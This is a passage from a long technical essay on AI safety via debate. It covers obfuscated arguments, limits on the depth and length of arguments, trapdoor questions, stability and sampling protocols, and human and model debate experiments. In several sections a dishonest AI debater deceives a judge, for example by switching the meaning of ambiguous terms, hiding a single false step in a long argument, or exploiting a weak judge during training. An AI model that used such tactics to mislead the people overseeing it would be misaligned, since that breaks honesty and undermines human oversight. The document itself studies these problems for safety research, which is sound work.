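A board game illustrates what lies beyond MA. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, with 30 options at each, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. A complete winning plan needs a reply to every sequence of the opponent's 20 moves, and there are about 3 × 10²⁹ such sequences. A strong player may be right about who wins without being able to write down such a plan, and nobody knows a short witness that works for all games of this kind.

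The limit on the debaters' computation is realistic, but P is a crude way to describe it, because a trained model draws on what it learned from a very large amount of earlier computation. Barnes and Christiano therefore state the practical limit relative to training. They say that debate may verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but that these arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model.

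The claim that dishonest debaters can generally build such arguments has the least support. It rests on the factoring example, the construction in formal logic and a set of physics questions. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes wrote that the general recipe might well fail, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

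Judges can sometimes tell the two kinds of argument apart, as with the proof of a primality test. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise such cases in general. The test questions with secret answers were one attempt at such a protocol.

The step to random checking is better justified if human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can then find a false subclaim with substantially fewer queries than theirs. A protocol that needed substantially fewer would have to use some known structure in people's answers.

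The last step follows almost directly from the definition of MA. The argument doesn't even have to be short, as long as a short program can produce any step on request, because the program can then serve as the witness. But MA covers the questions a judge can settle with a polynomial amount of work, and that work could include a million human judgements. Doubly-efficient debate also covers problems in MA, and it needs only one human judgement when people's answers are fixed. Adding an opponent can therefore greatly reduce human effort even if it doesn't extend the range of questions the judge can settle.

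The argument gives a good reason not to expect realistic debaters to reach PSPACE, but it doesn't prove that MA is the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether there is something in between, where the honest side always has an efficient strategy even though no trace of manageable length exists.

### How serious the loss is

Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano considered this a serious problem. Experts use concepts that laypeople lack, and may trust those concepts because of long experience. In 2025, Barnes gave the example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing translated text. It may translate well, but it has no compact argument for any particular translation because its evidence is spread across everything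 it has read in both languages.

Yet Barnes also expected practical debates to stay within this limit. A reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand, then quote and challenge passages from each other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how debate would probably be run in practice. The drawback, as with any full trace, was the written argument's length.

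Buck Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) argues that scalable oversight methods are mainly useful for AI systems that take many actions, each of which people could assess given enough time. The reviewer needs to know only how good the proposed action is, not what the best possible action would be. If a project can pay for 10,000 hours of review and its systems take 100,000 actions, each action gets six minutes. A flaw that takes a day to find will then go unnoticed, even though people are capable of finding it.

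On this view, a method is valuable if it gives better supervision at the same cost, whether or not it reaches a larger complexity class. A co-author of doubly-efficient debate, commenting on the essay, described that work as the purest example of this in debate. Shlegeris expected the early AI systems that transform society to be not much smarter than people, so a review that used the project's whole budget would miss few of their dangerous actions, but a review with a realistic budget for each action might miss many.

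The right amount to spend on each review also depends on how many training examples models need. If larger models need fewer, developers could afford to spend much more on judging each example, and longer written arguments would become practical. Shlegeris acknowledged, however, that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the entire project, in which case it makes no difference whether people can't check it or can't afford to.

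## Capping the depth and length of an argument

The simplest way to keep a debate within a budget is to limit its size in advance. The limit can apply to how many statements the debaters exchange (*rounds*), how many times they split a claim into smaller ones (*depth*), or how many words or steps they may write (*length*).

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020 limit both the depth and the length of an argument. A debater supports its claim with two to four subclaims, and the claim and subclaims together may take up at most 250 characters, or about 40 words. Objections to the other side's argument may take up another 250 characters. The debaters then start a new round about one disputed objection, and repeat this until they reach the depth limit. With four subclaims per argument, six rounds are enough to reach any of 4,096 claims, and the judge has at most 6,000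 characters to read, or about 1,000 words.

Under these rules, each round also goes one level deeper, but in general two debaters can argue about a single claim for ten rounds without splitting it. In doubly-efficient debate, the exchange can end after one trace and one accusation, although the trace may be a billion steps long. The halving version of that protocol takes about 30 rounds for the same computation, but each message only has to describe the program's memory at one moment. Capping either the number of rounds or the length of messages therefore tends to increase the other.

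### What a fixed number of rounds can settle

Irving and colleagues worked out what each extra statement adds when the debaters have unlimited computing power. One statement extends the questions the judge can settle from P to NP. With two statements, the judge can settle questions such as whether a given circuit could be replaced by an equivalent one with at most 100 logic gates. The first debater presents a circuit of that size, the second presents an input for which it supposedly gives the wrong output, and the judge tests that one input.

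In general, a debate with *n* statements lets the judge answer questions at level *n* of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. Debate covers all of PSPACE only if the number of statements can grow with the size of the question. Most complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved it.

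The theorem assumes that the judge can decide correctly after the last statement. In the holiday example, the judge would pick Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, depending on where the debate stopped. A cap in the wrong place can therefore change the winner, and it is hard to know in advance how many replies a question needs. In Irving and colleagues' version, the debate continues until one debater has no reply it thinks would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier.

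Extra rounds matter less when the debaters have limited computing power. If Barnes and Christiano are right that a judge can then trust only conclusions in MA, more rounds cannot extend debate to levels above the second, because MA lies within the second level. More rounds can still shorten the messages or reduce the judge's work.

### What a depth cap protects against

A depth cap alone hardly limits the size of an argument. Irving and colleagues point out that repeated halving can turn even an argument that seems to be one long sequence into a shallow tree. A million steps need only 20 halvings.

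Greater depth makes it harder for an honest debater with limited computing power to find an error. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with counting. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have rough estimates for larger ones, but both know the total for one very large range. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 1,000 too high and spreads the surplus evenly, so that each half is about 500 too high and each quarter about 250. The estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so the honest debater picks at random. After ten halvings the surplus is about one, and after 20 the remaining range has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error.

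With a cap of eight levels, the claimed count for the final range would still be about four too high, and an exact count would expose the lie. But the debaters must be able to make that exact count. If they can do so for ranges of up to 1,000 numbers, this cap limits them to questions about ranges of up to 256,000.

### When the statements are too short

Barnes and colleagues soon found that 250 characters were too few to define an unfamiliar concept. In a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could include the air or leave it out. It could also mean the ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside.

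A dishonest debater can exploit this by claiming that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*, where *X* is true in one sense and implies *Y* only in another. If the opponent attacks the first claim, the debater says it meant the first sense, and if the opponent attacks the second claim, the debater switches to the other sense. The honest debater would have to explain the switch within its own character limit. The judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity either, because the honest debater's short statements are ambiguous too.

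The same problem affects long computations. The halving protocol works because the debaters can state exactly what is in the program's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can give only a vague description of the midpoint and later interpret it to fit whichever half the opponent disputes.

Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, in which an earlier copy of the debater has to explain what a phrase meant without information about what is now in dispute. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose witnesses are exponentially long. That result again requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

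### A million steps that become a trillion

A length cap also limits which AI reasoning the debaters can explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that reaches its answer in *N* steps, each of which may consult a heuristic learned in training. People cannot check the heuristic's answers directly. In the simplest version, an explanation of one of these answers that people can check has as many steps as the question is long. If each question is about *N* long, the full explanation takes about *N*² steps.

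For *N* = 1 million, that is a trillion steps. A model that writes 1,000 steps a second would finish the short version in 17 minutes and the full one in 32 years. With a cap of a million written steps, the AI system could explain only about 1,000 steps of its own reasoning.

The extended Church–Turing thesis rules out an exponential gap between the two versions but does not limit the exponent of *N*. The post gives the example of *N*¹⁰⁰, which would turn a million steps into 10⁶⁰⁰. Even *N*² steps would be too many for many purposes.

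The debaters could avoid most of the writing by expanding only the step in dispute:

1. The first debater writes out the *N* steps in its own concepts.
2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The first debater expands that step into *N* steps that people can check.
4. The opponent names one of these.
5. The judge checks it, putting at most one question to a person.

The first debater now writes 2*N* steps, or 2 million, which takes about 33 minutes at the same speed. With *k* levels, the argument takes about *kN* steps instead of *N* to the power *k*. For three levels, that is 3 million steps instead of 10¹⁸.

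The second move is flawed because the heuristic may not be able to answer some questions. A dishonest debater can build its argument entirely from such questions and answer them so that exactly one answer is false, without either debater knowing which one. The list of intervals that hides a number's factors is an example.

The protocol saves almost all of the work if the opponent can locate the error, but almost none otherwise. An opponent that can't locate it would need half of the steps expanded, or 500 billion written steps, for an even chance of exposing the lie.

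### Planting problems with known answers

The proposed repair uses made-up test questions whose answers the opponent secretly knows, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls *trapdoor* questions. At each level, the opponent may either name a wrong step or put a trapdoor question to a fresh copy of the first debater. If the copy can answer it, the opponent must go back to the real argument and dispute a step there. If the copy cannot, the opponent may continue the debate on the trapdoor question, where it has the advantage of knowing the answer.

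The proof-of-work puzzle is the counterexample. Suppose its scrambling function, a cryptographic hash function *h*, turns 512 bits into 256. Given a 256-bit string *x*, the problem is to find another 256-bit string *w* for which *h*(*x*, *w*) is all zeros. To plant a question, the opponent needs a matching pair *x* and *w*. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷.

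Planting becomes easy if the question specifies a random target *y* as well as *x*, and asks for a *w* with *h*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. The opponent picks *x* and *w* at random, evaluates *h* once to get *y*, and keeps *w* secret. Nobody without *w* can feasibly answer this question or tell it apart from one whose target was chosen at random. So a trapdoor can be easy to make for one problem and infeasible for another that is about equally hard to solve.

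The post also considers a general condition that would guarantee trapdoors. Under this condition, whenever debaters might have to find a *w* that passes some test, they are about as likely to have to find a *w* that fails it. The opponent could then choose *w* first and ask whichever of the two questions it solves. But this condition would force the debaters to handle problems that are far too hard. For example, it is easy to decide whether a network has a route of at most *k* links between two points. If the test is reversed, the problem is to decide whether there is a route of more than *k* links that never visits a point twice, and no fast method for that is known.

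Some obfuscated arguments may not need trapdoors. A reply below the post notes that for tasks such as finding the best option, an opponent with more computing time can often find a better one. Researchers could give each side extra time in turn and see whether the result changes. This would not help with factoring, where a lot of extra work may bring no visible progress until the factors appear.

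### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

The most detailed evidence about depth and length in ordinary-language debates comes from human debates that Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues ran at OpenAI. At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the results. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were also unreliable with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters could avoid questions and draw attention away from the weak parts of their case.

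The team then introduced the structured rules with 250-character limits and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the problems well, but the judges often got them wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

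The structure made evasion harder, but honest arguments grew to about 30 claims with less than half expanded. One argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims and had reached the bottom on only one branch. Its author expected to lose if the judge examined one of the claims, because there was no suitable Wikipedia quotation to support it, and would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

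The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom because small doubts compound over a long argument. Suppose a correct argument depends on 60 claims, and the dishonest debater says that each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 claims are true would be only 55%, which casts serious doubt on the conclusion. To reject this, the judge must be able to tell a claim that is certain from one that is 99% likely, in a subject the judge doesn't know well.

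A depth cap would have stopped these arguments before they reached claims that the judge could assess. Without one, a dishonest debater could keep a debate going indefinitely by repeating the same question. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by deducting a small part of a debater's score for going a level deeper and ending the debate when neither side would accept the deduction. These results come from a few physics problems and human debaters, so they show that honest arguments can exceed a practical limit but not how often they do.

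### Do extra rounds help the judge?

Early experiments with written arguments found no benefit from either one or two rounds. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus up to three short excerpts from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could also look at the story. They did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments. In pilot tests, changing the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference.

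One possible reason was that neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second. Those who got excerpts without arguments scored 74.8% both times. In a version that rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure, accuracy with arguments rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments, but accuracy without arguments also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%, after judges received more excerpts. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. We can learn little from this experiment about arguments too long to read, since these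 judges could consult the whole story.

More recent experiments use language models as both debaters and judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and another said whether it was right, with a weaker model as judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong answers. Compared with hearing the proposer alone, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

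Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference for the three pairs that benefited. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases, so a single critique provided nearly all of the gain. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also often summarised the critique without checking it, and more rounds did not help with either problem.

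Elasky and colleagues measured only how well judges assess given answers. Extra rounds may matter more during training, when a model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training with one, two and three turns, using an AI model as the judge. When the judge was deliberately weakened, each added turn made the verdicts more reliable and the trained model more accurate. With all three turns (a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal), the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only the first two.

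### Longer debates are harder to game

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, studied the same question in 2026 without training any models. It used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes many answers and the researchers keep the one that the judge rates highest. Generating more answers selects more strongly for whatever the judge rates highly. If the judge is easy to fool, this favours convincing answers over correct ones.

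The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model that answered only "yes" or "no". The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical theorems to prove in Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in 5% to 60% of attempts. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique.

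On the programming questions, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Both also helped on the visual puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the critique helped, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy while making the proposer more convincing.

More rounds also mean more text, so Arcadia Alignment ran a comparison in which the proposer could think for as long as the longest debate but had no opponent. Debate still did better on the programming questions and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals made no detectable difference overall compared with using typical ones. The results were similar for 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

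These short debates can leave a decisive calculation unchecked, as one published example shows. A proposed program used an incorrect formula for the average length of a random walk that starts at the centre of a tree and visits every point. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour. Each trip back to the centre and out again then takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other neighbour, so the rest of the walk takes four steps on average. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error in this case. The critique that won completely, which Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample, gave 4. The judge was right to reject the program, but the decisive calculation was wrong, and the debate had no step for redoing it.

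The findings of Elasky and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment are compatible. A rebuttal may add little when a judge assesses a fixed set of answers, yet help when selection or training exploits the judge's mistakes. But rounds can also produce agreement without better answers. This is clearest in a different kind of AI debate, in which several models discuss a question and revise their views. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that in a panel of six models, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous decisions from 55.4% to 95.3%, and two more raised it to 99.3%. Accuracy hardly changed in the study as a whole. Discussion can also improve accuracy up to a point. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the improvement came between the first and fourth rounds, with very little after that.

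In these model experiments, a "deeper" debate has more replies about one complete answer. None of the experiments splits an answer into subclaims and follows one down several levels, which is where obfuscated arguments arise. Arcadia Alignment names protocols that do this as a next step, but its current method would be expensive for them because the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Three rounds already require about 52,500 calls and $500 per question.

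## Refusing arguments that one wrong step would overturn

A cap on depth or length treats two arguments of the same size alike, even if one would still hold after a dozen mistakes and the other would fail after one. *Stability* measures this difference. In a stable argument, small errors in the subclaims can cause only small errors in the conclusion.

### Measuring how much depends on each subclaim

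Some claims have several subclaims, and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns their truth values into a verdict on the claim. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if reversing all their truth values would reverse the verdict. In a chain where every step must hold, each step is a sensitive set by itself. In a majority vote over 99 subclaims, 66 of them true, a sensitive set must include at least 17 of the 66.

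*Fractional block sensitivity*, or ρ, comes from query complexity, the study of how little of its input an algorithm has to read. To calculate it, give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ:

ρ = min Σ *t*(*i*) over all subclaims, subject to *t*(*i*) ≥ 0 and Σ *t*(*i*) ≥ 1 over the members of every sensitive set.

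- In a chain of 100 steps, every step needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 100. For any chain, ρ equals the number of steps.
- In a vote with 66 of 99 in favour, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With exactly two thirds in favour, ρ approaches 4 as the number of votes grows.
- In a vote with 50 of 99 in favour, a single error among the 50 reverses the result. Each of them needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

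If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. With an error rate of 0.1% per subclaim, the verdict can be wrong up to 10% of the time for the chain, 5% for the narrow vote and 0.4% for the clear vote. An obfuscated chain with one false step in 100 reaches the ρε limit, because its conclusion is certainly false even though the error rate is only 1% per step.

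Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the idea to checking a combined analysis of scientific studies by dropping one study at a time and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Fractional block sensitivity is a more demanding test. For example, a vote with 51 of 99 in favour still passes if any one supporter switches sides, but two switches would reverse it, and its ρ is 25.5.

### A debate that samples one subclaim per level

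The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 puts a limit on ρ. Their example is an AI agent that has carried out a social science project and must defend a statistical assumption in it. The assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Before the debate, everyone agrees on this rule for combining subclaims, on the depth *d* and on the highest sensitivity allowed. The debate then proceeds as follows:

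1. The prover states its answer to the question.
2. It splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the prover's claim, the prover loses.
3. The opponent calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it exceeds the limit, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, with chances proportional to the weights *t*(*i*).
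5. The prover must defend its answer to that subclaim in the same way, until the debate has gone *d* levels deep.
6. A person answers the final subclaim. The prover wins if its own answer matches.

In the vote with 66 papers in favour, the opponent draws each of the 66 with equal probability and ignores the other 33, because falsely conceding a paper cannot help the prover.

To see why sampling works, suppose the prover's claim is wrong. Correcting the prover's false answers would reverse the verdict, so these answers form a sensitive set with a total weight of at least 1. All the subclaims together weigh at most ρ, so the opponent draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each later level, so the debate ends on a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

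The opponent can work out the weights from the combining rule and the prover's stated answers without knowing which answers are false, so the prover gains nothing by making the subclaims hard to judge. But the rule has to be simple. The weights for a vote or a chain are obvious, whereas an irregular rule for 99 subclaims could have an enormous number of sensitive sets.

With 99 subclaims per split and a depth of 3, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. If the highest sensitivity allowed is 4, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. After 293 runs, which require people to answer 293 questions, the chance that a lie survives them all is at most (63/64)²⁹³, or just under 1%.

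The number of runs depends heavily on the margin of the vote. The table assumes that every claim, at all three levels, is supported by the same number of its 99 subclaims.

| Subclaims in favour | Errors needed to reverse the vote | ρ | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 109 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 746 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 3,545 |
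| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

With 66 in favour, 268 runs are enough because the exact sensitivity is slightly below 4. With 50 in favour, sampling is worse than checking everything because the conclusion depends on only 50³ = 125,000 bottom-level subclaims.

Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same argument with one human answer, but a debater would have to write out all 970,299 bottom subclaims. Under the sampling protocol, the prover answers 99 subclaims at each level, or at most 87,021 over 293 runs. The difference grows with depth. At a depth of 6, the argument has about 941 billion bottom subclaims, while the prover answers about 11 million subclaims and people answer about 19,000.

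Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over many questions and requires the estimator to adapt to the particular prover. Li and colleagues expect their stronger guarantee to make training more stable. But the signal from a single debate may be weak, because a prover that lies on every question could still win 63 debates out of 64. Developers would then have to run many debates per question or train on a difference of less than two percentage points.

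The calculation also treats a person's answer to a bottom subclaim as the truth. If people contradicted a correct answer 1% of the time, an honest prover would survive all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. Letting the prover lose a few runs would fix this, but an honest prover would lose 1% of runs and the protocol is only guaranteed to catch a lying one in 1.6%, so telling them apart would take many more runs.

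### Why cleverer sampling would not help much

Li and colleagues also proved that checking requires at least on the order of ρ^*d* queries if human judgement is a black box. This holds even if an honest opponent and the judge work as one checker that can see the whole argument, question the prover freely and choose each query based on earlier answers.

Suppose that this checker makes at most *m* queries about an argument whose sensitivity is at least ρ at every split. There is then another possible set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

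*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*.

For ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and 99% reliability, this comes to 63 queries. The protocol uses 293, less than five times as many, so there isn't much room for improvement.

However the checker spreads its queries over the bottom subclaims, some sensitive set for the whole argument receives at most a 1/ρ^*d* share of the queries. In their proof, Li and colleagues flip only the human answers in that set. This reverses the conclusion, but the checker usually receives the same information as before.

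The queries in this bound include the opponent's own predictions of what people would say, so the bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks a person a single question but the opponent goes through the entire trace. The result sets a minimum on the total checking done by the judge and opponent, and does not by itself rule out using fewer human answers.

The bound also depends on the bottom questions being distinct and their answers being unrelated as far as the checker knows. If all 100 steps of a chain ask the same question, one answer settles them all. Li and colleagues suggest two ways around the bound: using some known structure in human judgement, or having the opponent exploit the prover's computational limits. They have no protocol for either. A prover can also look for a different argument for the same conclusion, since the bound applies to each argument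 separately and a less sensitive one takes less work to check.

### The 2025 condition and its correction

The stability condition comes from prover-estimator debate, where an honest prover needs it to win. Suppose the prover has a correct argument with 100 essential steps. A dishonest estimator can reply that exactly one step is false but it doesn't know which. It gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99%. The prover knows that every step is true, but whichever step it picks, it can show an error of only one percentage point in the estimator's probability.

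An honest estimator would give the same reply to an obfuscated argument. The rules cannot reward that reply in one case and punish it in the other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the correct chain fail. They describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety, because the estimator can still defeat false arguments that are unstable.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition of stability. The original limited the error in each subclaim's *conditional* probability, which is its probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition limits the error in its *marginal* probability, which is its probability when the answers to the other subclaims aren't known.

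Suppose a claim is decided by a majority vote among three true subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. But a dishonest estimator can claim that the subclaims fail in pairs, with a 0.5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each subclaim still has a 1% chance of being false, but the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time. The original definition did not cover estimates like these. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, corrected the theorem and proved that the new condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity.

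The original theorem relied on arguments in which errors at least halved from one level to the next. This is impossible under the corrected definition. Unless the subclaims are irrelevant to the verdict, some set of them can always reverse it, so ρ is never less than 1 and an argument can at best keep errors from growing.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work for setting up the problem in a way that allows meaningful proofs, but wrote that the result should not be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for debate. The difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

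Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that debaters could usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The people in the 2020 experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that a protocol might recognise when debaters could tell which part of an argument was flawed. Irving agreed with this assessment, and the announcement left open whether most questions have stable arguments.

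The 2026 work does not change this. The sampling protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and given the lower bound, a better way of choosing subclaims is unlikely to extend that class. Barnes's second hope would require an opponent that has some information about where the errors are.

### When many sources share one mistake

Stable arguments often rest on many pieces of evidence, which could all have the same flaw. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate included a method for making arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that asking people about the evidence could not establish that it was independent.

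*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, shows why it matters whether errors in the evidence are independent. Suppose there are 11 pieces of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of the pieces are wrong only 0.03% of the time, and with 101 pieces the figure falls below one in 10²². But if all the errors come from one shared blind spot, a majority are wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. Checking individual pieces would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

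Even a weak correlation between errors limits how much additional evidence can help. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, averaging 1,000 pieces of evidence reduces random variation only as much as averaging about 91 independent pieces, and no amount of evidence can reduce it more than 100 independent pieces would. By the post's worst-case bound, a vote among pieces that each have a 10% chance of being wrong could then still fail about 0.6% of the time.

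The objection applies to the method from 2025 but not to the corrected definition, which makes no assumption about how errors are related. For 101 pieces of evidence that all support a claim, ρ is 101/51, or about 2. A 10% error rate can therefore make the verdict wrong at most 20% of the time. The shared blind spot makes it wrong 10% of the time, which is within this limit. However, the corrected definition doesn't take into account whether errors are independent, so extra evidence no longer pushes the limit on the error towards zero.

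In the sampling protocol, the effect of a shared mistake depends on whether people can recognise it. Suppose that all 66 papers in favour of a claim use the same faulty dataset. If people can recognise the fault, all 66 subclaims are false and any draw will produce a false one, so the correlation makes the lie easier to catch. If people can't recognise the fault, every check will favour the prover, and limiting the sensitivity doesn't prevent this.

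The dataset could also be sound and each paper correct, but the 66 papers together might provide no more evidence than a single study. Every subclaim would then be true, but the rule that a majority of papers establishes the claim would be wrong. The theorems assume that this rule is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct verdict. Sensitivity, which measures how much the verdict depends on the subclaims, can be low even if the subclaims are poor evidence for the claim.

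The rules could require the prover to add a subclaim that the papers are independent. The conclusion would depend entirely on this subclaim, so it would need a weight of 1, which raises ρ from about 3.9 to 4.9. The opponent would draw it in about one run in five. The increase in ρ is small, but a person may eventually have to decide whether the papers are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people could do this accurately even for three pieces of evidence. The forum post suggests estimating correlations from a prover's past debates, but notes that a patient adversary could first build a clean record.

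### Long deductive chains

This restriction mainly excludes long chains of deduction. In her comments on the 2025 version, Barnes gave the example of a proof that requires every step to be correct. A dishonest version may contain a single error, and mathematicians have sometimes missed such errors. Barnes and Christiano point to incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

Splitting a chain into smaller pieces doesn't make it more stable. A debater can divide a million steps in half 20 times, and each split has a sensitivity of only 2, which is below a limit of 4. But the sensitivities multiply, and 2²⁰ is about a million. A single run has about a one-in-a-million chance of catching one false step, so 99% confidence takes nearly 5 million runs, while checking every step takes only a million checks. The limit on each split therefore excludes chains like this only when combined with a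 limit on the number of runs.

Backing up each step with more evidence does not help against a dishonest debater either. Suppose a debater supports every step of a 1,000-step chain with three pieces of evidence and lets the majority decide. If errors are independent and each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong step falls from nearly 100% to about 26%. But a dishonest debater doesn't make its errors at random. It needs only two false pieces of evidence under any one of the 1,000 steps. The sensitivity rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

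The original and corrected definitions of stability differ in the same way. Under the original definition, a prover with enough independent evidence could make any efficiently checkable computation stable. The corrected definition excludes any argument in which every route to the conclusion passes through a long chain, however much redundancy the prover adds. The single-system protocols for stable computations in *How to Avoid Debate* don't cover such chains either.

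Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, since people should distrust any argument that fails if even one of its imprecise human judgements is wrong. This is persuasive for evidence such as published studies. If each of 1,000 judgements has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one is almost certain to be wrong, even if everyone is honest.

The case for refusing these arguments is less persuasive when the steps are precise. A long proof can be entirely reliable if each step follows strictly from earlier ones. Software has the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could defend its code with many tests, so that no single test decides the matter. That may be good evidence that a program usually works, but a program can pass thousands of tests and still have a security hole. The claim that it has none depends on every part of the code, so combining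 test results cannot establish it.

An argument with only a few essential steps can still be checked efficiently. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that each paper is correct only if ten particular steps in it are correct. The sensitivity is about 3.9 for the vote and 10 for each paper, which multiply to about 39. The opponent then needs 177 runs for 99% confidence, while a full check would cover 660 steps. With 1,000 essential steps in every paper, the opponent would need about 18,000 runs, each ending in a judgement about one step of one paper.

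## Why steps that rest on human judgement limit what can be checked

Computer scientists have ways to check an enormous computation quickly, even when a single wrong step would change its result, but these methods need every step as explicit code, which nobody has for human judgement. They therefore can't replace debate when some steps rest on human judgement. The theorem IP = PSPACE, from 1992, shows that a judge limited to quick computations can settle every problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted *prover*, with no opponent. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads a few random bits will probably notice any error. Succinct cryptographic proofs compress the evidence for a long computation into a short message, and *How to Avoid Debate* notes that they are already in wide use.

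### Why the checker needs explicit code

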